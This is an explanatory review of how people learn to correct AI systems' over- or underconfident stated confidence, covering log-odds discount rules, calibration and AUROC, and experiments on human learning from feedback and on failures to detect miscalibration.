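# Learned corrections for AI over- and underconfidence: how people form them, when they fail, and whether deployers should publish them

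## What a discount rule is and when it is correct

Many AI systems attach a measure of certainty to their answers, such as a percentage beside a suggested diagnosis or the phrase "almost certain" in a chat reply. People who work with one system for long enough often stop taking that measure at face value. For example, an overseer (anyone who decides whether to accept, check or reject an AI's output) might notice over some months that an assistant's "90% sure" answers are right about 70% of the time. The overseer then starts to read every 90 as a 70. A discount rule is this habit of converting an AI's stated confidence into one's own estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. Despite the name, the rule can also raise the figure, if the system is right more often than its stated confidence suggests.

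Such gaps occur in practice. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six language models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions of general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. GPT-5.2 most often reported 95, and 85% of those answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68% of the questions, and 79% of those answers were right. Both models have since had successors, which may not have the same gaps.

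### Basic terms

Stated confidence is how sure the AI says or shows it is, as a number or in words. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares three ways to measure it: the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether an answer is true, a percentage the model writes, and a verbal phrase, which the researchers convert to a number by spacing the phrases evenly between 0 and 1. An overseer who reads "fairly sure" has to make a similar conversion before applying a discount.

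Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Under the standard definition, given in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a judge is perfectly calibrated if events assigned a probability of p percent happen p percent of the time. A calibration curve plots the share of right answers against stated confidence, and a perfectly calibrated system's curve runs along the diagonal. The curve falls below the diagonal where the system is overconfident and above it where the system is underconfident. Expected calibration error, a common summary number, sorts answers into bands of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bands, so zero is perfect.

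Experimenters sometimes use overall averages instead. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) held an AI's accuracy at 70% and counted it as overconfident when its average stated confidence was 80% and underconfident when the average was 60%. This approach is reasonable for an experiment but less helpful to an overseer, because the overseer has to interpret one stated confidence at a time and an average can hide opposite errors at the two ends of the scale.

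Overreliance is accepting wrong outputs, which overseers risk when they take overconfident figures literally. Underreliance is rejecting right outputs, which they risk when they discount too steeply. Outcome feedback means learning afterwards whether the AI was right. A correction factor is a discount rule that someone else has measured and published for overseers to apply. The deployer is the obvious candidate to publish one. This is the organisation that puts an AI system in front of users, whether or not it built the model.

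### The rule in log-odds

The simplest discount rule subtracts a fixed amount, such as 20 points, from the stated confidence. This fails at the bottom of the scale, where 10% becomes minus 10%. It also treats a drop from 99% to 79% as equal to a drop from 70% to 50%, although the first is a much larger change in odds. The first drop takes the odds from 99 to 1 down to a little under 4 to 1, and the second takes them from 7 to 3 down to even.

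Researchers therefore usually work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). Log-odds are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it, and they have no upper or lower limit, so one can add any constant and still convert back to a legitimate probability. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, an experiment on how people learn to correct an AI's confidence, use this form:

log-odds of the overseer's estimate = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

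The intercept b is baseline trust, which moves every estimate up or down. The slope w is confidence sensitivity, which sets how strongly the estimate follows changes in stated confidence. An overseer with b = 0 and w = 1 accepts the AI's stated confidence unchanged. When b = 0 and w is between 0 and 1, the rule pulls every figure towards 50%. When w = 0, the overseer ignores stated confidence, and when w is negative, the overseer's estimate falls as stated confidence rises. The rule is correct when b and w match the intercept and slope of the AI's calibration curve, drawn on the same scale.

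The same form also applies outside AI. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) applies it to any forecaster, human or machine, and *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) fits it to prediction-market prices, where a slope below 1 means that prices are too extreme. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer, and their own initial probabilities had an average slope of about 0.28. At that slope, with b near zero, a stated 90% corrects to about 65%.

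In the opening example, a stated 90% has log-odds of 2.20, and a true 70% has log-odds of 0.85. If w stays at 1, the shift b is the difference, −1.35. The same shift moves a stated 70% from 0.85 to −0.50, which converts back to about 38%, whereas subtracting 20 points would give 50%. A third overseer might leave b at zero and flatten instead, with w = 0.386, which also turns 90% into 70%. The three rules agree only at a stated 90%, the one point in the table where the overseer has evidence.

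| Stated confidence | Subtract 20 points | Shift (b = −1.35, w = 1) | Flatten (b = 0, w = 0.386) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 21% | 50% |
| 70% | 50% | 38% | 58% |
| 90% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 95% | 75% | 83% | 76% |
| 99% | 79% | 96% | 85% |

These differences change decisions. If the overseer accepts any answer that is more likely right than wrong, an answer stated at 70% is accepted under flattening and rejected under the shift, while subtraction puts it at exactly 50%. If the overseer skips checking when the corrected confidence is above 90%, an answer stated at 99% goes unchecked only under the shift. Experience with answers marked 90% cannot settle which rule is right, and experience elsewhere on the scale may be scarce. In Dai and Wang's data, each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its reports. An overseer of such a system learns the right correction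 well for two or three stated values and extrapolates to the rest.

The log-odds form also has limits. A stated 100% has infinite log-odds, so no choice of b and w, short of setting w to zero, can turn Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated 100% into 79%. The overseer has to remember that correction separately. Some calibration curves are also not close to any straight line. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) reports a confidence score whose accuracy reached about 75% near a score of 0.2, dropped to about 63% near 0.5, peaked near 90% around 0.8 and then declined. A rule cannot be right for this score if it assumes that a higher score always makes a correct answer more likely, or always less likely.

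### Habits that resemble a discount rule

General distrust is a lower opinion of the AI's answers themselves. An overseer can think an AI is excellent and still treat its 90% confidence as 70%, or think it is poor but find its confidence scores accurate. Li and colleagues asked participants separately about their trust in the AI's confidence scores, its predictions and its overall capability. Participants who received feedback on each task and a notice that the AI was overconfident reported lower trust on all three measures than participants who received neither, although the AI was right 70% of the time in both groups. The notice concerned only the confidence scores, so the lower trust in the AI's predictions and capability went beyond what a discount rule requires.

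Psychologists who study advice measure the weight a person gives to it relative to their own opinion. The formula is (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate). Someone who guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, hears 500 from an adviser and settles on 430 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The average weight was 32% when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

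People may give advice a low weight because they doubt the adviser or because they trust themselves, and the formula cannot distinguish the two. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), people judged the direction of moving dots with advice from seven artificial advisers. Participants gave their own judgement too much weight even when they were told how accurate and how well calibrated both they and the adviser were. So a person can have the right discount rule and still use the advice poorly.

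Software can also make the correction before the user sees anything. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits the same b and w to a sample of answers already marked right or wrong. The sample can be small. *Pinocchio* (2026), a method for estimating a language model's uncertainty from outside, cut its expected calibration error from 0.271 to 0.050 with about 100 marked examples. A simpler method, temperature scaling, adjusts only the slope. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that temperature scaling cannot calibrate a model that always states more than 50% and is right less than half the time, because changing the slope never moves a figure from one side of 50% to the other. Gemma3-1B, a very small model, got about a quarter of a set of school science questions right. Temperature scaling reduced its calibration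 error from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. Likewise, an overseer who only moves an AI's stated confidence closer to 50% will go on believing an AI that is usually wrong.

If the deployer and the overseer both correct for the same overconfidence, the overseer will trust the system too little. For example, if a deployer recalibrates its system to report 70% where it used to report 90%, and the overseer still applies the usual log-odds shift of −1.35, the overseer will estimate a 38% chance of being right for answers that are right 70% of the time.

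### Why no rule can rescue uninformative confidence

Calibration and discrimination both make stated confidence useful. Discrimination is the tendency of right answers to carry higher confidence than wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none.

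A discount rule with positive w changes an AI's confidences but keeps their order. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that inflating all of a model's confidences by the same amount doesn't change its AUROC, and neither does undoing the inflation. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) states the general result that no order-preserving recalibration can add discriminating power. A negative w reverses the order, which helps if the AI tends to be more confident when it is wrong, but not if its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right.

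*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a numerical example. An AI attaches 0.9 confidence to every answer, 80% of its answers are right, and all the wrong ones confuse minutes with hours. If each estimate is scored by its squared distance from the outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the average error is 0.17. A perfect discount rule converts 0.9 to 0.8, which lowers the error to 0.16 but no further. The estimates are now perfectly calibrated, but the overseer still can't tell which fifth of the answers to reject. Someone who noticed the confusion between minutes and hours could bring the error to zero, but only by reading the answers. Dey and colleagues show that the error always splits into noise in the outcomes, differences between answers that the confidence figure doesn't capture, and error in the conversion, which is the only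 part a discount rule can reduce.

Real systems come close to the example. Shen found that Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly with an AUROC of 0.509. The right discount rule for it is to read every stated confidence as roughly 89%, which is accurate but doesn't help anyone choose what to check. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, put trivia questions to seven small models and found that on average 91.7% of their confidence reports were 95% or higher. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports AUROC between 0.53 and 0.60 for the stated confidence of four models. Dai and Wang's larger models did better, ranging from 0.74 to 0.88, so their corrected figures can help a reader choose what to check.

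### When a fixed rule stays correct

A discount rule summarises how stated confidence related to accuracy in past answers. It applies to the next answer only if that relation still holds, which requires the model, the mix of tasks and the way of eliciting confidence to stay the same.

The model has to be stable because b and w describe one version of one system. After a silent update, which changes a deployed system's outputs without usable notice to users, an overseer may be left with a correction for the old version. Even a compatible update, which adds no errors on cases the earlier version got right, may change the confidence figures without changing the answers.

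The mix of tasks matters because the 70% in the opening example is an average. If answers marked 90% are right 80% of the time on coding questions and 60% of the time on legal ones, accuracy is 70% over an even mix of the two. Over a week of only legal work it falls to 60%, even though the AI hasn't changed.

The condition on elicitation is easier to overlook. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the probability that five open models gave to the words of their answers on four question sets. They kept the answers fixed and varied the text before them. After a bare question, the average probability was 0.149, below the models' accuracy in 18 of the 20 model and question-set combinations. After a prompt that asked for a best guess and its probability, the average was 0.732, above accuracy in all 20. An overseer who saw these scores would need to raise them in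 one setting and lower them in the other, for identical answers. The response scale also matters. When Dai and Wang told models to report confidence between 60 and 100 instead of 0 and 100, the reports clustered towards the top of the scale and separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

Small changes of wording seem to do less harm. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the ten confidence measures it tested held fairly steady when the prompt changed and the answer kept its meaning. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two similar confidence instructions on 100 questions with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the resulting scores. Correlation is a weak test here, because if the new wording had raised every score by ten points, the correlation would have been perfect but every overseer's rule would have been wrong.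 Shen's check is closer to what an overseer needs because it looked at how high the scores were. With a reworded prompt, the median stated confidence of three small models stayed between 0.90 and 0.95.

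## How people learn a correction from feedback

People can learn to discount an AI's confidence fairly accurately from about 50 answers if they find out whether each one was right. The main evidence is an experiment with 200 participants that Li and Steyvers reported in March 2026. On each of 50 trials, a participant saw how confident an AI was, predicted whether it was right, and immediately learned the outcome. Participants could not work out the answers themselves, so any improvement had to come from learning what the confidence figures meant.

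Each participant dealt with one of four AIs. All four were right half the time, so someone who ignored the confidence figures would have predicted correctly on about 50% of trials. They differed in how their stated confidence related to their accuracy. The standard AI had no built-in bias. The overconfident AI was more likely to be right than wrong only when it stated more than about 73% confidence, and for the underconfident AI that threshold was about 27%. The fourth AI was less likely to be right when it stated higher confidence.

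| AI's confidence pattern | Correct predictions, early | Correct predictions, late | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate, early | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% | 24 points | 72 points |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% | 10 points | 74 points |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% | 24 points | 76 points |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% | −16 points | 38 points |

Participants improved with all four AIs. They ended at nearly the same level with the three whose confidence rose with accuracy, so by the end the bias had almost no effect on their performance. With the reversed AI, they started below chance, as one would expect if they took high confidence as a good sign, and finished well below the level they reached with the other three.

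The last two columns follow from the first two. A hit is a prediction that the AI is right when it is right, and a false alarm is the same prediction when the AI is wrong, which in practice would mean overreliance. If the AI is right half the time, the accuracy of these predictions equals 50% plus half the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. With the overconfident AI, that difference grew from about 10 percentage points to about 74. People can widen it by accepting more right answers or fewer wrong ones, and the parameters Li and Steyvers estimated suggest participants did both.

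The confidence figures in this experiment must have been mostly higher for right answers than for wrong ones, because otherwise nobody could have predicted 86% to 88% of outcomes from confidence alone. For an AI whose accuracy rises steadily with its confidence, those scores imply an AUROC of at least 0.86 to 0.88. The language models in Dai and Wang's study reached that level at best, so overseers of most real systems would learn from noisier figures and make more errors than these participants, even with a perfect discount rule.

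### The learning rule

Li and Steyvers explain the improvement with a learning model in which baseline trust (b) and confidence sensitivity (w) both change a little after every outcome. The model's underlying straight line in log-odds has long been used to describe human judgement. Zhang and Maloney (2012), in *Ubiquitous Log Odds*, found very similar distortions of probability across cognitive, perceptual and motor tasks. *The bounded log-odds model of frequency and probability distortion* (2019) reports that these distortions are typically linear in log-odds and that experimenters can shift both the slope and the intercept. Feedback could therefore plausibly shift them too.

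On each trial the learning model goes through four steps. Here x stands for the log-odds of the AI's stated confidence.

1. The participant forms an estimate that the AI is right. The log-odds of this estimate are b + w × x.
2. The outcome arrives and counts as 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The prediction error is the outcome minus the estimate.
3. Baseline trust changes: new b = b + (learning rate for b) × prediction error.
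4. Confidence sensitivity changes: new w = w + (learning rate for w) × prediction error × x.

This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which two psychologists proposed in 1972 to explain how animals learn that one event predicts another. Under this rule, more surprising outcomes lead to more learning. An outcome that the participant fully expected produces a prediction error near zero and changes almost nothing. *Learning to be confident* (Le Denmat, Desender and Verguts, 2026) proposes that people may learn their confidence in their own answers in a similar way, from the gap between how sure they were and how things turned out.

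The x in the fourth step determines how much an answer can change the slope, w. At a stated 50%, x is zero, so the outcome changes b but not w. At a stated 99%, x is about 4.6, and a surprise can change w a lot. Below 50%, x is negative, so the effect on w changes direction. If the AI states 10% and is wrong, the prediction error and x are both negative, so their product raises w. The increase makes sense because a wrong answer given with low confidence is some evidence that the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy.

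The learning model has four learning rates, because b and w can each change at one rate after a right answer and another after a wrong one. Li and Steyvers estimated these rates by Bayesian multilevel inference, according to their talk abstract in MathPsych's *Human-AI Interaction* (2026). This method fits each participant separately but uses data from the whole group to stabilize the individual estimates.

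### One confident error, worked through

Participants who faced the overconfident AI started with an average b of 0.62 and a w of around 0.5. Their learning rates for b were 0.29 after a right answer and 0.46 after a wrong one, and their rates for w were 0.55 and 0.05.

Suppose the AI states 90%. The log-odds of 90% are 2.20, so the log-odds of the participant's estimate are 0.62 + 0.5 × 2.20 = 1.72, or about 85%. The AI is then wrong, so the prediction error is 0 − 0.85 = −0.85.

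Baseline trust falls by 0.46 × 0.85 = 0.39, from 0.62 to 0.23. Confidence sensitivity falls by 0.05 × 0.85 × 2.20 = 0.09, from 0.50 to 0.41. The next time the AI states 90%, the log-odds of the participant's estimate are 0.23 + 0.41 × 2.20, or about 1.12. This corresponds to an estimate of about 75%, ten points lower than before the AI's confident mistake.

The mistake also lowers the participant's estimates for answers at other confidence levels. For an answer stated at 60%, the estimate drops from about 69% to 60%, although the participant has learned nothing directly about answers at that level. This happens because almost all of the change is in b, which applies to the whole scale.

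Suppose the AI states 90% again and is right. The prediction error is only +0.25, but the learning rate for confidence sensitivity (w) after a right answer is eleven times the rate after a wrong one, so w rises from 0.41 to 0.70. b recovers slightly, to 0.30.

| | b | w | Estimate for a stated 60% | Estimate for a stated 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.62 | 0.50 | 69% | 85% |
| After a wrong answer stated at 90% | 0.23 | 0.41 | 60% | 75% |
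| After a right answer stated at 90% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 64% | 86% |

After one failure and one success, the participant's estimate for a stated 90% returns to its starting value, but the estimate for a stated 60% is five points lower. Over many trials, this pattern lowers baseline trust and steepens the slope. The participant gradually stops believing the overconfident AI's mid-range confidence figures but still believes its highest ones.

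### Where the learned rules ended

By the fiftieth trial, participants had learned which way the AI was biased. With the overconfident AI, b had fallen to about −1.9, and with the underconfident one it had risen from 0.57 to about 2.5. With the standard AI it fell from 0.61 to 0.27, which corrected some initial excess trust. Participants had also learned to pay far more attention to the AI's confidence, with w rising in all three groups from between 0.45 and 0.65 to between 2.7 and 2.9.

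The table below converts these values into estimates, using b = 0.62 and w = 0.5 for the starting rule and w = 2.8 for both final rules.

| Stated confidence | Starting rule | Final rule, overconfident AI | Final rule, underconfident AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | under 1% | 3% |
| 30% | 55% | 1% | 53% |
| 50% | 65% | 13% | 92% |
| 70% | 74% | 62% | 99% |
| 90% | 85% | 99% | over 99% |

In the column for the overconfident AI, the learned rule cuts a stated 50% to 13% but raises a stated 90% to 99%, although people who have learned to distrust an AI might be expected to lower its 90s. The rule does both because its slope is so steep. Most of the correction falls in the middle of the scale, where the AI's stated confidence was 50% or slightly higher and its answers were usually wrong.

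The 99% should not be taken too literally, because participants predicted only whether the AI was right, and a slope estimated from such predictions may partly reflect how consistently people apply a cutoff. Someone who thinks the AI is right 80% of the time when it states 90% confidence, and so predicts "right" every time, looks the same in the data as someone who is certain it is right.

An overseer who accepts any answer that is more likely right than wrong accepts when b + w × x is above zero, so the cutoff is x = −b/w. For the overconfident AI, this is 1.9/2.8, or 0.68 in log-odds, which is a stated confidence of about 66%. The ideal cutoff was near 73%. For the underconfident AI, it is −2.5/2.8, or −0.89, which is about 29%, and the ideal was near 27%.

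Participants learned an almost exactly right rule for the underconfident AI, but they corrected slightly too little for the overconfident one. The average participant would still have accepted an answer that the overconfident AI gave with 70% confidence, even though such an answer was more likely wrong than right. However, participants had started with a cutoff of about 22%, and in log-odds they covered roughly six-sevenths of the distance to the ideal cutoff.

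For participants with the underconfident AI, the starting values put the cutoff at about 24%, already close to the ideal 27%. People's initial overtrust happens to suit an AI that understates its confidence. Yet only 62% of their early predictions were correct, because the starting slope was too shallow. Under the starting rule, they would have given a stated 10% a 37% chance of being right and a stated 50% only about a 64% chance. They improved mainly by distinguishing more sharply between low and high figures, which both raised hits and cut false alarms.

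A notice that the AI is underconfident would not help an overseer in this position much, because they trust the AI about the right amount overall but barely distinguish a confidence score of 40 from one of 80.

### Which outcomes taught people most

The learning rates differed between right and wrong answers, and which was higher depended on the AI. With the overconfident AI, baseline trust changed more after wrong answers (0.46 versus 0.29), and confidence sensitivity changed more after right ones (0.55 versus 0.05). The opposite was true with the underconfident AI, where baseline trust changed more after right answers (0.51 versus 0.14) and confidence sensitivity after wrong ones (0.49 versus 0.04). The rates were closer to equal for the standard and reversed AIs.

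Li and Steyvers interpret this as people giving priority to the most informative errors. Baseline trust responded most to mistakes at high confidence, which are the clearest sign that an AI is overconfident, and to right answers at low confidence, which are the clearest sign that it is underconfident. A simple explanation for the pattern in w is that when an underconfident AI is wrong, its stated confidence tends to be very low, so x is strongly negative and the error raises w. For an overconfident AI, right answers at very high confidence also raise w.

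Research on how people learn from rewards offers mixed support for the idea that people attend to what is informative. Pulcu and Browning, in *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards*, varied how much information good and bad outcomes carried and found that people adjusted their learning rates. Gershman (2015), in *Do Learning Rates Adapt to the Distribution of Rewards?*, found evidence against a related prediction. Participants mostly learned faster from outcomes that were worse than expected, almost regardless of how common rewards were. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, a review, reports the opposite tendency: people generally give too much weight to good outcomes and to evidence that confirms what they already believe.

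A fixed preference for good or bad news doesn't explain Li and Steyvers's results, since it would produce the same asymmetry with every AI. But "strategic" may overstate what the participants did. They couldn't know on the first trial which AI they had, and the learning model uses one set of learning rates for the whole session. Those rates may just be the numbers that best reproduce a successful path from the starting values to the final ones. The evidence that people reached roughly the right rule is much stronger than the evidence about how they divided their attention while learning it.

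### When higher confidence means a wrong answer

Participants who noticed the reversal could get as much information from the reversed AI as from an AI with ordinary confidence, by predicting "wrong" when its confidence was high and "right" when it was low. Li and Steyvers counted people as learners if they predicted more than 60% of outcomes correctly over trials 31 to 50. By this standard, 44% of participants with the reversed AI did not learn, compared with less than 15% with each of the other three AIs.

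The true share of people who missed the pattern may be somewhat higher, because someone guessing at random would get the 13 out of 20 correct predictions needed to pass about 13% of the time.

Learners and non-learners started with similar, positive values of w, meaning they took the AI's confidence as a good sign. By trial 50, the learners' average w was −2.15, which matched the AI's actual slope, so they were now treating high confidence as a bad sign. The non-learners' average was 0.01, so they were ignoring the AI's confidence.

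This split makes the group average misleading. Across everyone who saw the reversed AI, w ended at −1.2, but that figure mostly combines the 56% of people who learned the pattern, at −2.15, with the 44% who didn't, at 0.01. It doesn't describe a typical participant who had half-learned the pattern. The late accuracy of 69% is probably a similar mix. If the non-learners were at chance, the learners must have been near 84%, almost as accurate as participants with the other AIs.

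In the learning model, learners and non-learners differed almost entirely in how fast w changed. After a right answer, the rate was 0.14 for learners and 0.04 for non-learners. After a wrong answer, it was 0.50 for learners and 0.015 for non-learners, more than thirty times as high. The two groups adjusted baseline trust at similar speeds.

Suppose a participant starts at the group averages, b = 0.6 and w = 0.59, and the AI states 90% and is wrong. At the learners' rate, w falls to about −0.37, so after one mistake the participant treats higher stated confidence as a sign that the AI is less likely to be right. At the non-learners' rate, w falls only to 0.56, and it would take more than twenty such mistakes to bring it down to zero. A non-learner had little chance of reaching that point, since the AI was wrong on only about 25 of the 50 trials, and not always at high confidence.

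These rates describe the failure precisely but don't fully explain it. Li and Steyvers estimated them from the same predictions they used to sort people into learners and non-learners, so people whose slope reversed were bound to show fast changes in slope. Researchers still don't know why some people were so much readier than others to consider a reversal.

Older research explains why a reversed relationship is hard to learn. *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs* (Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues) reviewed decades of experiments in which people learned to predict one quantity from another. People start out expecting a rising straight line, and they learn rising relationships much faster than falling ones. Labels also affect learning. If experimenters call the quantities "price" and "quality" but make quality fall as price rises, people learn more slowly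 than they would with neutral names, though they gradually adjust. "Confidence" is a similar label, because people who see the word already expect the relationship to run in a particular direction.

The successes are also consistent with the same review, which reports that people can learn a simple straight-line relationship in well under a hundred trials; 50 were enough for the three easier AIs. People also predict new values between familiar ones almost as accurately as the familiar ones, while their predictions beyond the familiar range go in the right direction but are less accurate. Learned corrections may behave the same way, so an overseer who has seen many answers stated at 70% and 95% can probably handle an 85%, but should be warier of a 30%.

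Relationships that rise and then fall are even harder to learn. Some AI confidence scores have this shape, and an overseer is likely to learn them slowly or not at all. In the experiments, people learned such curves better when the examples ran from low values to high than when they came in random order, but an AI's answers don't arrive sorted this way in ordinary work.

### Beliefs that stay put

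Under the learning rule, every surprise changes a person's beliefs at least slightly. Another experiment suggests that this describes averages better than it describes individual people.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials for each. After every trial, they saw the correct answer and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time. They were judging the AI's general reliability, which is close to what b measures, and had no confidence figures to interpret.

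Biswas and colleagues compared the changes in these ratings with those of an ideal Bayesian learner, who treats an initial belief as if it came from a certain number of past answers. If a belief of 70% counts as ten past answers, then seven were right and three were wrong. One more wrong answer makes it seven out of eleven, or about 64%. To find out how many past answers a participant's belief counted as, the researchers asked in advance what the participant would think after one right answer and after one wrong one. People moved in the correct direction but only about half as far as the ideal learner, so in this example their rating would typically drop by about three points instead of six.

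Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalyzed the same 7,200 trials and found that 67.3% of the ratings did not change by even one point after feedback. Among the ratings that did change, the average response was 0.95 of the Bayesian benchmark, compared with 0.49 across all ratings. The low overall average therefore seems to come mostly from people not changing their ratings, rather than from everyone moving half as far as they should. Among the ratings that changed, seeing the AI succeed instead of fail made a difference of about 19 points. People were more likely to change their ratings after bigger surprises, and slightly more likely to do so in the first three trials of a task than later on.

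Counting only the ratings that changed inflates the second figure, because it drops the trials on which people responded least. Some people may also have changed their minds slightly without bothering to report it. But some of the unchanged ratings seem to reflect unchanged beliefs. Participants who never changed a rating in 30 trials saw feedback just as surprising as everyone else's. By the end of a task, their beliefs were off by 29.5 points on average, compared with 21.1 points for the others.

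Many of Li and Steyvers's participants may have learned in the same uneven way, keeping one view of the AI for several trials and then changing it abruptly. The smooth curves for b and w would look much the same, because averaging many jumps at different times produces a gradual slope. The smooth rule may be good enough for a deployer who wants to know how a whole population of users will adapt. But it is a poor guide to any one overseer, who might ignore nine confident mistakes and then respond to the tenth.

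The two experiments also differ in how well people did. Slow updating does less harm over many trials with an unchanging AI, because small adjustments in the right direction add up. Li and Steyvers gave people 50 trials with one AI, and Biswas and colleagues gave them ten per task.

### What the experiment made easy

Li and Steyvers name three limits of their study. All of them make the task easier or simpler than ordinary work with an AI.

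Everything happened in one session, so nobody knows how much of the correction people would have kept a week later or whether they could have applied it to another system. An overseer who uses an AI a few times a day would need weeks to see 50 answers and could forget earlier ones in the meantime.

Feedback was also immediate and complete. The learning rule needs feedback because it can't compute a prediction error until the outcome is known. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when people find out the outcome late or never. In other experiments, people were much less alert to an AI's bias. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), for example, most participants working with a miscalibrated AI did not detect the miscalibration.

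Finally, participants could not form their own view of the answer, whereas overseers often can in practice. This might help or hinder learning. A doctor who can see that a diagnosis is wrong gets feedback without waiting for the outcome. But a doctor who wrongly disagrees with the AI may count a right answer as a mistake and learn the wrong correction.

An earlier experiment, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), shows that people with their own opinions still use an AI's confidence. Its 110 participants answered each question before seeing the AI's advice. Four of the five AIs were right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Participants' final accuracy was 67% when the AI's confidence carried no information (an AUROC of 0.5) and 78% when the separation was nearly perfect (0.99). The fifth AI was right only 55% of the time, but its AUROC was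 also 0.99 and its users also reached 78%, so informative confidence made up for its lower accuracy. But the experiment compared how informative the AIs' confidence was, which leaves open how well people correct for a bias while also weighing their own judgement.

Each AI also kept the same bias for all 50 trials, a simplification that matters most for people who rely on a learned correction over a long period. The results therefore show how quickly people can learn a correction, but not how quickly they would abandon one that had become wrong. Under the learning rule, an overseer whose AI changed would start to adjust only after seeing new outcomes, and one who had stopped checking outcomes would keep the old b and w indefinitely.

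## Why many people form no correction or the wrong one

Most people do not notice a moderate bias in an AI's confidence when nobody tells them which answers were right. Li and colleagues found this in the first of their two experiments, in which 126 people decided whether city photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80% depending on the group, varying by up to 15 points from photo to photo.

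After ten practice photos, participants said whether they thought the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident AI were right, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Most people in both groups thought the AI's confidence was about right, and they trusted it as much as people with the well-calibrated AI did.

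The bias still affected their decisions on the next 30 photos.

| AI's average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Overreliance | Underreliance | Gain in accuracy from using the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (well calibrated) | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |

The three rates have different bases, so they can be compared within a column but not across a row. People accepted more wrong answers when the AI was overconfident and rejected more right ones when it was underconfident. A 10-point bias in either direction removed about two-fifths of the benefit of having the AI, although its answers were right just as often. A likely reason is that people compare the AI's stated confidence with their own. Someone who is 75% sure of their answer has a reason to switch to the AI's answer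 if it states 80% confidence, but not if it states 60%.

However, the practice photos gave participants almost no chance to discover the bias. Participants were never told which answers were right, and knowing would not have helped much, because an AI whose 80% confidence was accurate would still get seven or fewer photos out of ten right about a third of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people take confidence figures at face value by default, but weak evidence about whether they could learn to correct them.

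### Learning who is accurate without correcting their confidence

More evidence doesn't always produce a correction. In *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022), 60 people watched two fictitious human advisers guess 120 times which of two pictures showed a certain kind of alien. Each adviser used a slider to indicate a guess and their confidence in it, and then the true answer appeared. Every 30 trials, participants also saw each adviser's number of correct answers and average confidence.

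Participants then placed 60 bets of their own. They couldn't see the pictures, and the two advisers always disagreed, so participants had to decide whom to believe based on how sure each adviser was and what they remembered about each one.

Half the participants had watched a well-calibrated adviser and another who was right equally often but whose confidence was about 15 points too low. They should have added 15 points to the underconfident adviser's stated confidence, and so sided with that adviser unless the other was more than 15 points surer. Instead, they favoured the well-calibrated adviser even when that adviser was up to about 4 points less sure. The other half had watched an overconfident adviser, whose stated confidence they should have cut by 15 points. On average they didn't cut it at all, although individuals varied widely.

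These participants had been paying attention. In a separate block of the experiment, some of them watched two advisers who were equally confident but not equally accurate, and they shifted their choices towards the more accurate one by about 13 points, close to the ideal shift of 15. Stanciu and Fiser included this block to check that people understood the task, but the shift was also a correction, because when two advisers sound equally sure and one is right more often, at least one of them must be miscalibrated. Participants seem to have learned how often each adviser was right without comparing this with how sure the adviser was.

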